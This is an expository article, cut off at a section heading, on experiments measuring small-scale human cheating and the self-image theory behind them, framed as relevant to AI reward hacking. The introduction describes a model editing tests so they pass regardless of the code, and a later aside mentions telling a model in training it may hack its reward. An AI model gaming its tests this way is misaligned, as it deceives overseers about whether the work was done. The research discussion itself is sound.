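# Self-image and identity appeals in research on human cheating, and what they suggest about reward hacking in AI

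## How researchers measure cheating they cannot see

Over the past two decades, psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on small cheating for money by ordinary people who know that nobody can catch them. A student might claim a better score than she earned, or say a coin landed heads when it landed tails. A popular idea in this research is that people limit their cheating because they want to keep seeing themselves as honest, and that reminders, mirrors or a change of wording can make them cheat less. Some of the experiments behind this idea did not replicate in other laboratories, and some used fabricated data.

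The idea also interests people who study reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its test or reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model that has to repair a faulty program may edit the tests so that they pass whatever the program does. This resembles the situation in the human experiments, where a payoff depends on a score that people can raise without doing the work. If an honest self-image restrains people in that position, perhaps an honest identity could restrain a language model.

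### The puzzle

The standard economic account of rule-breaking comes from Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it (more of whatever he values) than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker meant the account to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. In its simplest form, a person who would gain *g* by cheating, and lose *f* if caught, cheats whenever *g* is larger than *p* × *f*, where *p* is the probability of getting caught. If there is no chance of getting caught, *p* is zero, so any gain is worth taking and the largest available gain is the best choice.

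People lie far less than they could when nobody can check their reports. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies in which 44,390 people in 47 countries privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and earned money according to what they reported. On average, they passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical task with a top prize of $1, people would average about 50 cents if everyone were honest and $1 if everyone lied as much as possible. The actual average was 62 cents. Raising the stakes barely changed this, even though the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50.

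So something other than fear of punishment holds people back. One possible explanation is self-concept maintenance, the theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest. To test this theory or any rival, researchers need to measure cheating in a way that leaves people sure they won't be caught.

### Four ways to tempt someone

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely made the matrix task famous in 2008. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the procedure in detail with the original researchers' help in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. Each participant gets a sheet of 20 grids of numbers and has four minutes to find, in as many grids as possible, two numbers that add up to exactly 10 (such as 3.81 and 6.19). Two participants, drawn at random, receive $10 for every grid solved. People in the control group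 hand in their sheets, and the experimenters check them. The others tear the sheet out, keep it, and write on a separate slip how many grids they solved. This is often called the "recycle" group because in many versions participants put the sheet into a recycling bin or a shredder. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, both groups should solve about the same number of grids. Researchers estimate cheating by subtracting the control group's average score from the average the recycle group reports.

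Half of the 20 grids had no solution, which participants did not know. Participants also timed themselves, so a person could cheat by working past the time limit and then truthfully reporting how many grids they had solved. The original experiment compared the number of grids the recycle group claimed to have solved with the number the experimenters could verify on the control group's sheets. When Verschuere and colleagues compared what both groups claimed, people who kept their sheets after a neutral warm-up reported only 0.15 more grids than the control group, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was 0.56 grids when they used the control group's verified scores instead. Some of the larger gap may be cheating, but control participants who found a pair and forgot to circle it also add to it.

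Coin-flip studies don't need a control group, because the odds of a fair coin are known. For *How subtle linguistic cues prevent unethical behaviors*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an online version in Japan, presented as a test of psychokinesis. Participants found a coin at home, flipped it ten times while trying to influence it with their minds, and reported the number of heads. They earned about 10 yen for each head they reported. An honest group should average five heads.

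The private die roll works on the same principle and gives more detail. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, added it to the end of other laboratory sessions in Zurich. Students read on a screen that they would get a bonus for filling in a questionnaire, and that a die roll would determine the amount. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. They were to roll the die, memorise the first number, and type it in. The instructions encouraged them to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that the number face up at the end would not reveal the first roll. The experimenters stayed out of the room.

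The fourth method involves no physical event. Christopher Bryan and colleagues asked people to think of a number from 1 to 10, then told them that an even number paid $5 and an odd number paid nothing. The method lacks a reliable honest benchmark, because people who try to produce random numbers tend to favour odd ones. An honest group should therefore win less than half the time, but nobody knows how much less. Guo and colleagues dropped the method for this reason, and because it is hard to treat a number in somebody's head as a fact that a report could contradict.

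### What a group average can tell

In all four tasks, the researcher never learns what any one person saw. A student who reports ten heads out of ten may be lying, or may be the roughly one person in a thousand who flips ten heads. Researchers can detect cheating only across many people, where luck averages out.

An honest person who flips a coin ten times gets five heads on average. If people report a share *c* of their true tails as heads, the average report becomes 5 + 5*c*, so a group average of 5.33 implies that they misreported about 7 percent of their tails. The average would be about the same if everyone fudged a little or if 7 percent of people claimed ten heads and the rest reported honestly, but the first possibility fits the self-image theory much better. The estimate is also fragile, because in a group of 30 honest people, luck alone would push the average to 5.33 or above about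 one time in eight.

In the matrix task, how restrained people look depends partly on the highest score they think they could get away with, because the share of possible cheating they did can only be calculated against a maximum. Suppose the control group actually solves an average of 3.5 grids out of 20 and the recycle group reports 6.2. The recycle group added 2.7 grids out of a possible 16.5, or about 16 percent of the possible cheating. But participants might reasonably think that nobody would believe a score above 10. They could then add only 6.5 grids, and the same 2.7 would be about 42 percent.

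Die rolls allow a finer reading, because the whole spread of reports carries information. These were the reports of 389 first-time participants in Zurich:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated the share of honest people from the reports of a 6, which paid nothing. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so the 6.4 percent who reported one were presumably honest. Honest people roll a 6 only one time in six, so they should make up about 39 percent of the total (6 × 6.4). The reports of a 5, which paid the most, gave an estimate of how many people lie as far as they can. A 5 was reported by 35 percent of people, but only 16.7 percent would have rolled one, an excess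 of 18.3 points. Some people who would always claim a 5 really did roll one, and correcting for them (multiplying by 6/5) gives at most 22 percent. Far more people also reported a 4 than would have rolled one, so some of them lied but claimed a franc less than they could have, which is hard to explain as a simple weighing of gain against risk.

Not all of this restraint is honesty, though. When the same researchers removed the die and let 34 people simply pick a payoff, five still took less than the maximum, presumably so as not to look greedy. Nor is a person's restraint a fixed quantity. Among 111 students who happened to take part twice, the share reporting a 4 or a 5 rose from 52 to 77 percent. (Across the pooled studies, Abeler and colleagues found the opposite: repeated reporting went with somewhat lower claims.)

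The 39 percent figure also rests on only the 25 people who reported zero, and sampling error alone could move it by about 15 percentage points either way. The problem is much worse in smaller studies. *Meaningless Means #3*, a post by Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) on Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural research, discusses an experiment in which 60 German students privately flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for each tail they reported. Nobody reported zero tails. *The Truth About Lies*, a large meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, had therefore recorded that 100 percent of the students lied. But even 60 honest students would report only about four zeros. If half of the students had been honest, there would still have been roughly a 15 percent chance that nobody would report zero. Gerlach and colleagues accepted the point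 about small numbers, but replied that their main measure was the average report, not the share of liars.

Researchers can record the truth in secret or use games that let them see each lie. In the sender-receiver game, one player knows a fact and sends another a true or false message about it, and the experimenter knows the fact too. But the sender has to guess how the receiver will react, so the choice to lie is partly strategic. Being observed can also change what people do. Abeler and colleagues moved the random draw onto a computer so that they could recover each person's true result afterwards, with a double-blind procedure that kept the results from being traced to names. People still over-reported significantly less than they did with a private draw, so a task that exposes individual liars partly measures how much people mind being exposed.

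Abeler and colleagues list several studies in which people who over-reported in private draws also cheated more in real settings, which suggests that the laboratory results have some relevance outside the laboratory.

### When a difference between groups means something

Raw levels of cheating are hard to compare across studies. Of the 163 coin-flip results that Joe and colleagues examined, 48 came from a single project that offered a Lindt chocolate as the prize. People lie less for chocolate they may not want, so an average over such studies partly reflects which prizes researchers chose. The more informative experiments keep the task the same and change one thing, such as a sentence in the instructions, for a random half of the participants.

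Researchers put these differences on a common scale using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical score is from the average). They usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In one of the original matrix experiments, two groups differed by 1.45 grids and the standard deviation was about 3, which gives a *d* of 0.48, a respectable effect for a two-minute prompt.

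Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and for an effect of a given size it depends mostly on how many people take part. Guo and colleagues calculated how many people were needed for a coin-flip experiment by Bryan and colleagues, which had compared three versions of the instructions in 99 people. If the reported effect was accurate, the experiment needed at least 174 people for 95 percent power. But small studies tend to overestimate effects, because with few participants only a large apparent difference counts as statistically significant (meaning, by convention, that chance alone would produce a difference that big less than one time in twenty). Guo and colleagues therefore halved the effect before planning their own version, which raised the required number to 681.

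Exaggeration becomes a problem for a whole field when journals mostly print significant results and the rest go unpublished, which is called publication bias. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) collected 286 tests from 99 of the articles in the Gerlach meta-analysis. Of these tests, 69 percent were significant, and suspiciously many fell just past the significance threshold. From this pattern, he estimated that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, should have been significant, and that exact repeats of the significant ones would succeed about 38 percent of the time. Both estimates are uncertain (the second could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 49 percent), and he coded every test himself, but his conclusions held up when he replaced a quarter of the tests with simulated results from well-run studies.

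I would not read this as a threat to the basic puzzle.

Pooled raw reports from tens of thousands of participants show that people take far less than they could, and this finding does not depend on any one comparison reaching significance. More specific claims, such as that a particular reminder or wording changes how much people cheat, are at risk.

The best remedy so far is the registered replication. Researchers write down the procedure and analysis for repeating an earlier study, and reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, so nobody can adjust the analysis to suit the outcome. Verschuere and colleagues did this for the matrix experiment with the *d* of 0.48. The original researchers vetted the protocol, and the team wrote its analysis code on simulated data before looking at the real data. Twenty-five laboratories took part, with 5,786 usable participants in total. In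 the main analysis, which covered the 19 laboratories that met the entry criteria, *d* was −0.04.

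## Why people cheat a little: the theory of self-concept maintenance

The experiment that those laboratories repeated was one of six in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008), and it tested only one consequence of the theory of self-concept maintenance. The three researchers wanted the theory to explain why people who care about honesty cheat at all, and why they cheat so much less than they could.

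### A range of dishonesty that costs nothing

People want the money, but they also want to see themselves as honest. Mazar and colleagues argue that most people can have both, because cheating a little doesn't change how they see themselves. A cheater can know how much he is claiming in tax exemptions, for example, without concluding that he is dishonest. Past a certain threshold, he can no longer avoid seeing the act as dishonest, and he has to think worse of himself.

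Mazar and colleagues propose that two things move the threshold. The first is categorization malleability, or how easily people can describe an act to themselves as something other than dishonest. Taking a ten-cent pencil from a friend feels easier than taking ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one, since friends often borrow pencils from each other. The second is attention to standards, or how much people have their own moral standards in mind when tempted. People who are thinking about their standards are bothered by smaller acts. Malleability depends mostly on the situation and attention on the person's state of mind, although the researchers concede that the two are often hard to tell apart.

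A simple formula captures the idea. Let *x* be the number of grids a person falsely claims to have solved, *w* the pay per grid, and *T* the threshold. The person's utility from cheating is

*U*(*x*) = *w* × *x* − *S*(*x*)

where *S*, the cost to self-image, is zero as long as *x* is no larger than *T*, and *k* × (*x* − *T*) above it. The number *k* is large and measures, in money, how much each further false claim hurts. Below the threshold, every extra grid brings in *w* and costs nothing, so there is no reason to stop early. Above it, every extra grid brings in *w* and costs *k*. As long as *k* is larger than *w*, the best choice is to cheat by exactly *T*.

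Several predictions follow:

- People cheat by a moderate amount, neither zero nor the maximum.
- Higher pay makes no difference unless *w* rises above *k*. (If the cost climbs gradually instead of at a constant steep rate, higher pay makes a small difference.)
- Anything that makes the act easier to excuse raises *T* and so increases cheating, and anything that draws attention to moral standards lowers it.
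- People who have cheated by *T* think as well of their own honesty as they did before.

Nobody can measure the threshold *T* in advance. Whether a group overclaims by two grids or five, researchers can take that number as the threshold. Moderate cheating therefore does little to confirm the theory, because almost any moderate amount would fit. The useful tests either try to move the threshold or check that factors the theory treats as irrelevant have no effect. Mazar and colleagues reported that people cheated more when they earned tokens to swap for cash, and not at all after a moral reminder or a signed honour code. Their other results concern pay, detection, other people and self-image.

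### Money, detection and other people

In Experiment 2, 207 students did the matrix task for either $0.50 or $2 a grid. On Becker's account, quadrupling the pay should have increased cheating, and a separate group of students who guessed the outcome expected a slight increase. Instead, students who could cheat overclaimed by about 2.8 grids at the low rate and 1.7 at the high rate, a difference that chance could explain. Working back from the published statistics, the true effect of the higher rate is probably between 2.7 fewer overclaimed grids and 0.4 more. The experiment was fairly small, but it is still decent evidence against a large increase in cheating.

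The result doesn't fit the formula neatly. If the threshold is a number of grids, students should have overclaimed by 2.8 at both rates. If it is a sum of money, students who were comfortable taking an undeserved $1.40 at the low rate should have overclaimed by only 0.7 of a grid at the high rate. The actual figure at the high rate was about halfway between the two. Mazar and colleagues suggest that the number of false answers and the amount of money both matter. That is plausible, but it means the theory would fit any figure from 0.7 to 2.8. They also limited the prediction to incentives that are "not too high", without giving a limit.

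Die-roll studies also suggest that higher pay has little effect on cheating. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the stakes, 32.5 percent of people claimed the top payoff, compared with 39.2 percent at the usual stakes, and the two sets of reports did not differ reliably. The studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled also showed almost no effect of stakes. But Gerlach and colleagues, who also included matrix tasks and sender-receiver games, list the size of the reward among the factors that dishonesty depends on, so stakes may matter for some kinds of cheating. Even where stakes have little effect, self-image isn't the only possible explanation. People might also react little to higher pay if they feel worse about a lie the more they gain from it.

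Experiment 5 tested whether people limit their cheating to avoid standing out. Mazar and colleagues told some students that the average person solved four grids and others that the average was eight. If students were worried about standing out, the second group should have claimed to solve more grids, but it did not.

Experiment 6 varied how easily the experimenters could detect fraud. In the most private version, people marked their own test, shredded all the evidence and took the money they claimed. According to Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's summary, people who could cheat reported about 10 percent more correct answers than people who could not, and nobody claimed a perfect score. Fear of getting caught can hardly explain why people took so little when they had shredded the evidence and could help themselves to the cash.

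### Do cheaters still think they are honest?

The theory's most distinctive claim is that a person can cheat knowingly without revising his self-image. Only Experiment 4 tested this directly. Forty-four students did the matrix task, and half of the conditions gave them a chance to cheat. They then filled in a ten-item personality survey, with two questions about their own honesty and morality hidden among questions on topics like classical music. After that, they unexpectedly learned that they would do a second matrix task, with the experimenter checking the answers, and they had to predict their scores. Each grid they solved earned $0.50, reduced by $0.02 for every grid by which their prediction was off.

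| | Could not cheat | Could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Grids reported, first task | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Predicted score, second task | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Grids solved, second task | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Rating of own honesty (0 to 100) | 85.2 | 79.3 |

Mazar and colleagues infer from the identical predictions that the cheaters knew they had cheated, because students who believed their inflated scores should have expected to do better than the others. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the cheaters were as overoptimistic as the honest group, whose predictions were about two grids too high. A student who believed he had solved 6.7 grids, and had no such optimism, would also have predicted about 6.3.

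The honesty ratings are weaker evidence. The group that could cheat rated itself 5.9 points lower than the honest group, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers concluded that cheating had not affected self-image. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points higher to 18 points lower. Two groups of 22 can reliably detect only a large effect (Cohen's *d* of around 0.85 or more), so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in self-image.

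The average also doesn't show how many students cheated. The group that could cheat reported 2.5 more grids per person, which could mean that everybody added two or three, or that five students out of 22 added 11 each and the rest were honest. In the second case, a gap of 5.9 points across the whole group would amount to about 26 points among the five cheaters, a considerable loss of self-regard. Asking students how honest they are in general is also a poor way to detect the effect of cheating for a few dollars, since a sensible person would judge himself on years of behaviour. A student who has just lied about his score may not be candid about his honesty either.

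Mazar and colleagues asked 39 other students to imagine somebody who solved four grids and reported either four or six. These students guessed that he would rate his own honesty at 67.6 if he reported four and at 32.4 if he claimed six. The actual ratings were much closer together, so people may overestimate how much a small lie hurts the liar's opinion of himself, provided that the cheating was not concentrated in a few students. A larger study would help. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, the paper's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat any part of the paper, and that attempt tested the moral reminder.

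### Why stop at four francs?

The excess of 4s among the reported Zurich die rolls is sharper evidence of where people stop cheating. Many people evidently lied but passed up another franc that they could have claimed without penalty.

Suppose that telling a lie feels equally bad whatever its size, so that lying has a fixed cost. Someone willing to lie at all might as well claim five francs. A fixed cost can therefore explain why some people are honest and others lie as much as they can, but it can't explain anyone in between.

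Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi show that this often can't be explained by assuming that each extra franc of lying hurts more than the last. Under that assumption, a person will inflate his roll by some fixed amount, say two francs. He reports a 4 when he rolls a 2, but when he rolls a 4 he reports a 5, since that pays the most. The people who move up to a 4 are offset by those who move from a 4 to a 5, so the share of reported 4s never exceeds one in six.

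The same arithmetic is a problem for the simple threshold formula. A person who can overclaim by *T* without harming his self-image should add *T* to whatever his roll pays, up to the maximum. Whether *T* is one franc or four, exactly one of the six rolls leads him to report a 4. Letting the threshold vary between people doesn't help, because none of them reports too many 4s. So a fixed limit on the size of the lie cannot explain the best-known example of partial lying. For the theory to work, the threshold has to depend on something else, such as how suspicious the reported number looks.

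Abeler and colleagues found that a more flexible lying cost can produce the pattern if it combines a fixed part with a part that grows with the size of the lie. Suppose a lie costs the equivalent of 0.8 francs plus a quarter of the square of its size. Someone who rolls a 4 could gain one more franc by lying, but the lie would cost 1.05, so he stays honest. Someone who rolls a 2 gains two francs by reporting a 4, at a cost of 1.8, so he lies. He doesn't report a 5, because that would gain him three francs at a cost of 3.05. Reports of 4 therefore include people who rolled a 2 as well as everyone who rolled a 4. This explanation doesn't require a concern with self-image, although self-image could be one reason why lying has a cost.

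### Being honest and looking honest

The other obvious reason to report a 4 is that it looks less like a lie than a 5. That reason applies only if people expect others to find a 4 more believable. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had 60 students guess what earlier participants had reported, and paid them for accuracy. Newcomers guessed on average that 28.2 percent had claimed a 5 but only 16.8 percent a 4, which is almost exactly the share expected from honest reporting, so a 4 would have seemed to them a good way to hide a lie. In fact it was only somewhat better than a 5. Based on the Zurich reports, at least 39 percent of the people who claimed a 4 were lying, compared with at least 52 percent of those who claimed a 5.

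People who lie about a die roll may take four francs instead of the maximum five so that they look honest to the experimenter. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this by making some students' takings anonymous. Each student took an envelope containing five one-franc coins, rolled the die, pocketed the winnings and sealed the remaining coins in a second envelope. Some left this envelope on their desk, where the experimenter could tell whose it was, while others dropped it into a box by the door, so that nobody could connect a student with an amount. If people lied to get four francs instead of five only to impress the experimenter, the students who used the box should have stopped doing so. Of those students, 24.1 percent took four francs and 32.9 percent took five, compared with 28.6 percent and 29.3 percent of the students who left their envelopes on their desks. Both differences are in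 the expected direction, but with about 140 people in each group they could easily be due to chance. Partial lying continued even when nobody could identify the liar, so self-image may help explain it.

Later experiments suggest a larger role for how people appear to others. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, had people report a randomly drawn number for money. Most liars claimed the top number, but partial lies were more common when the experimenters could not see what people had drawn than when they could check. This makes sense if people tell partial lies to look honest, which can't work on someone who already knows the truth. It is harder to explain by self-image alone, since the liar knows the truth in both cases.

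Abeler and colleagues examined many of the models that researchers had proposed and found eleven that could reproduce the general pattern of reports in earlier studies. They then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to rule some of them out. In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. Raising the share of winning draws from 10 to 60 percent raised the share of people who lied about losing by almost 30 percentage points. A dislike of lying for its own sake doesn't explain this increase, because claiming to have won after losing is the same lie whatever the odds were.

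The odds of winning matter a great deal to someone who wants to look honest. Suppose 30 percent of losers lie, whatever the odds. If 10 percent of draws win, 37 percent of people claim to have won, and nearly three-quarters of them are lying. If 60 percent win, 72 percent claim to have won, and only one in six of them is lying. A claim to have won is much less suspicious in the second case, so more people are willing to lie.

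In another experiment, Abeler and colleagues changed participants' estimates of how many others would report the better outcome. The estimates shifted by more than 20 percentage points, but participants' behaviour hardly changed. This rules out the idea that people lie as much as they think others do, at least in the forms the researchers modelled. In a third experiment, people over-reported less when the experimenters could find out the true draw.

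Only two models survived all the tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In one of them, a person who observes a true outcome *ω* and reports *r* gets

*U* = *u*(*r*) − *a* × *c*(*r*, *ω*) − *b* × *v*(Λ(*r*))

Here *u* is the value of the money, *c* is the cost of lying, and Λ(*r*) is the share of liars among people who report *r*, which *v* turns into a cost of looking dishonest. The weights *a* and *b* differ from person to person. People with a high *a* tell the truth even when nobody could suspect them, and people with a high *b* avoid reports that liars favour. A simple version, with a fixed cost for any lie and a second cost proportional to Λ, reproduced the pooled data and the new results well, but only when it included both costs.

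The main explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Can it produce too many 4s? | Does it predict more lying when wins are common? | Does it predict less lying when the experimenter can see the draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of lying | No | No | No |
| Fixed limit on the size of the lie | No | No | No |
| Fixed cost plus a growing cost | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of lying plus concern for looking honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
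| **What happened** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Wanting to look honest does not fully explain people's behavior either. Abeler and colleagues show that if people cared only about whether others thought they had lied, they would often all give the same report, which never happens. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018) propose a variant in which people dislike looking as though they cheated a lot, rather than looking as though they cheated at all. Under somewhat different assumptions about people's preferences, this variant can account for honest people, partial liars and people who take everything.

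### The audience in one's own head

Self-image may still enter this model in two places. Abeler and colleagues treat it as part of the aversion to lying, because a person who remembers both the roll and the report knows whether he lied. But a person might also be his own audience, as in the theory of self-signalling that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed. They argue that people don't have perfect access to their own values, and later remember what they did better than why they did it. People therefore judge what kind of person they are by their past behaviour, much as a stranger would, and they behave well partly to leave themselves favourable evidence.

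Self-signalling is similar to self-concept maintenance, except that in self-signalling people draw conclusions about themselves even from small acts of cheating. A small lie can therefore harm someone's self-image if an honest person would not have told it. The amount of harm depends on how common the behaviour is among dishonest people compared with honest ones. In Mazar and colleagues' theory of self-concept maintenance, small acts of cheating do not harm self-image because people don't draw conclusions from them.

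An inner audience could explain why people still stopped at four francs when they put their envelopes in a box. It could also explain the urn result, if people who have forgotten their draw find it easier to believe they really won when most draws win. Abeler and colleagues doubt this, because the report comes moments after the draw and it would be strange to remember the report but forget the draw. An inner audience also doesn't explain why people lie less when the experimenter can see the draw. A direct test would be better than my own interpretation, and it would have to vary what people can later remember about their draw while keeping the draw hidden from everyone else.

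### Many small cheaters, or a few large ones?

In *Cheating*, a blog post about the research, Ariely (2008) wrote that most of us are willing to be a little dishonest when tempted. The matrix experiments can't establish this, because a few people who cheated a lot among honest people could produce the same group averages.

In the Zurich die-roll experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about 20 percent of participants lied but did not claim the top payoff. Others were honest, and some would always take the maximum, so small-scale cheating is one pattern among several. The large honest group is hard to explain if people can cheat a little without harming their self-image, since claiming one extra franc would seem minor enough for anyone. Mazar and colleagues could reply that a die roll is hard to reinterpret, so many people cannot misreport it at all and still see themselves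 as honest.

Some students happened to take part twice. Of the 23 who reported a 4 the first time, 65 percent claimed a 5 the second time, compared with 66 percent of the 35 who had started with a 5. So the people who had apparently stopped short of the maximum did not have a stable limit. The honest group looks more stable, since the 25 students who reported 3 or less the second time had first-time reports close to what a fair die would produce. From this the researchers estimate that about a third of the repeat participants were honest both times. These groups are small, and some of the people in them were simply lucky, but the results fit a mixture of types of people better than the idea that each person allows themselves a fixed amount of dishonesty.

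In some versions of the matrix task, experimenters use a hidden code to match each person's claim to their sheet. Gerlach and colleagues found that a similar percentage of people lie in matrix tasks and die-roll tasks, but liars in die-roll tasks lie by considerably more. Few if any people in matrix tasks claim the maximum. Some of the false claims may not be lies, since people can miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair.

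People tell bigger lies about the die than about the matrix task, which is the opposite of what we would expect if malleability were the main influence on how far they go. A die roll leaves little to interpret, while a person doing the matrix task can tell himself that he had almost found the pair or would have solved one more grid with a few extra seconds. A simpler explanation is that big lies are more plausible with the die, because a 5 is as likely as any other roll, but hardly anybody solves 20 grids in a few minutes. The tasks also differ in other ways, including that one rewards luck and the other skill, so comparing them can't settle how much excuses matter. That requires experiments that keep the task the same and change only how easily people can excuse themselves.

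## Excuses and relabelling that make cheating easier

Mazar and colleagues illustrate how an excuse might work with the example of a man who takes either his friend's pencil or ten cents to buy one. Either way, he ends up with a pencil, and the friend is ten cents worse off and probably never notices. On Becker's account, the two acts are equally tempting because the gain, the penalty and the chance of getting caught are the same.

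What differs is how the man can describe the act to himself. He can say that he borrowed the pencil, that friends do this all the time, and that he would have lent one too. Honest people take pencils on the same terms, so he learns nothing bad about himself. It is much harder to find a description like that for taking coins out of a wallet. A convenient description therefore raises his threshold. (Researchers have tried a similar change of description on language models, by telling a model in training that it may hack its reward.)

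The pencil isn't a clean comparison, though. Most people mind losing a pencil less than having money taken from their wallet, so the man may be right that he has done less wrong. An experiment on excuses has to keep the harm, the gain and the risk the same.

### Tokens instead of cash

In Experiment 3 of their paper, Mazar and colleagues gave the matrix task to 450 students in three groups. The control group had their answers checked and solved 3.5 grids on average. A second group reported their own scores for cash and claimed an average of 6.2. A third group also reported their own scores but received tokens, which they exchanged for cash a few seconds later. They claimed an average of 9.4.

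Students overclaimed by 2.7 grids when paid in cash and by 5.9 when paid in tokens, a gap of 3.2. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 6 grids, twice the figure in the moral-reminder experiment, chance would typically move the gap between two groups of 150 by about 0.7 of a grid.

Mazar and colleagues attribute this to asking for an undeserved token not being quite the same as asking for undeserved money. But tokens may also have made students lose track of how much they were taking, which is closer to inattention than to an excuse, or made the session feel like a game, in which bluffing is normal. No group worked for tokens and had its answers checked by the experimenters, so tokens could in principle have changed how many grids students really solved, but a rise from 3.5 to 9.4 is implausible.

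Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly. The effect is larger than the moral-reminder effect that failed to replicate, and it was measured in more people, but I would still want to see it replicated before relying on it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest later test, in *Beyond monetary value*. They showed 116 students in China a series of faces for a fiftieth of a second each, too briefly for most people to tell men from women reliably. The students guessed the sex of each face, saw the right answer, and then marked their own guesses "correct" or "wrong". Some earned points for each "correct" and others earned money. In the points group, 77 percent cheated on more than two faces in a block of 60, compared with 55 percent in the money group. The size of the reward made no reliable difference, with 59 percent cheating for a possible 10 yuan and 52 percent for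 50.

This fits the idea that people find it easier to lie for something other than money. But the points never turned into cash, so falsely claiming them cost nobody any money. Reaching the target score also ended a tedious task early, and students who lie to get out of a boring experiment may feel that they are hardly cheating anyone. The gap could also plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 38 percentage points.

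### Reporting the best of three rolls

People may also find an excuse in something they happen to see. In *Justified ethicality*, Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011) had people roll a die privately under a cup and paid them according to the number they reported. Some rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. Their reports looked as though they had picked the highest of the three. People who saw only one roll lied less.

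In *Self-Serving Justifications* (2015), Shalvi and three co-authors explain this as the difference between inventing a fact and shuffling facts. Suppose a woman who is meant to report her first roll gets a 2, then a 5, then a 3. If she reports the 5, she at least rolled it, whereas after a single roll of 2 she would have to make it up. She breaks the same rule in both cases, for the same money and at the same risk. Shalvi, Dana and colleagues also found that people judged a lie less unethical when the liar had seen the desired number on a spare roll.

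Extra rolls might explain the surplus of 4s in the Zurich experiment, since Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi encouraged students to roll again. If 38 percent of the students were honest and everyone else reported the highest-paying of three rolls, about 28 percent of the dishonest students would report a 4 because they never rolled a 5, compared with one in six of the honest students.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
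|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| 38% honest, the rest report the best of three | 6.6% | 8.3% | 11.8% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 32.5% |

With 389 people, chance could account for the differences between the two rows. But the 38 percent is chosen to fit the reports of zero, and nobody knows how often the students actually rolled, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. The explanation also doesn't cover why people lie less when the experimenter can see the draw.

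A later experiment gives less support than its conclusion suggests. In *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017) gave 181 German students one paid die roll and two spare ones. One group made the spare rolls themselves, while the other two only saw rolls made by another participant. The groups reported similar numbers, averaging 4.35, 4.23 and 4.43. Bassarak and colleagues concluded that seeing a better number is enough of an excuse, whoever rolled it. They also concluded that two of the three groups fitted the pattern expected if people report the highest of three rolls.

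If everyone had reported the best of three rolls, the average would have been 4.96. All three groups' averages were at least two and a half standard errors lower, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. The overall average is equally consistent with 57 percent of the students reporting their best roll and the rest being honest, or with a third claiming a 6 whatever they saw. No group had only a single roll, so the experiment can't show that spare rolls increased lying.

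If spare rolls provide the excuse for cheating, a student who has just seen a 6 on one should claim a higher number for the paid roll than a student who has seen two 1s. Bassarak and colleagues found no such relationship. The students reported their own spare rolls, so the data may contain errors, but I think this result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. A questionnaire measuring how readily people excuse bad conduct didn't predict the reports either. Students who described themselves as creative did report somewhat higher numbers, possibly because they are better at inventing excuses.

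Other evidence is more favourable to the theory. Bassarak and colleagues cite Gächter and Schulz, who found the best-of-several pattern in different countries, and Abeler and colleagues, who found that people cheat more when experimenters tell them to test the die. But neither finding shows what people were thinking.

It is also unclear why anyone would need to see the better number. In *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (2024), Effron and colleagues point out that people can imagine how things might have gone without observing anything, and that nobody can rerun history to prove them wrong. Someone who rolls once can tell himself that he nearly rolled a 6. If an imagined roll excuses a lie as well as a real one, extra rolls should have little effect on cheating.

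In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) made the follow-up claim that people refrain from lying only if they have no excuse and enough time to think. They reported more lying under time pressure, but two direct replications of one of their experiments, with 428 and 297 participants, found no such increase.

### Unclear rules

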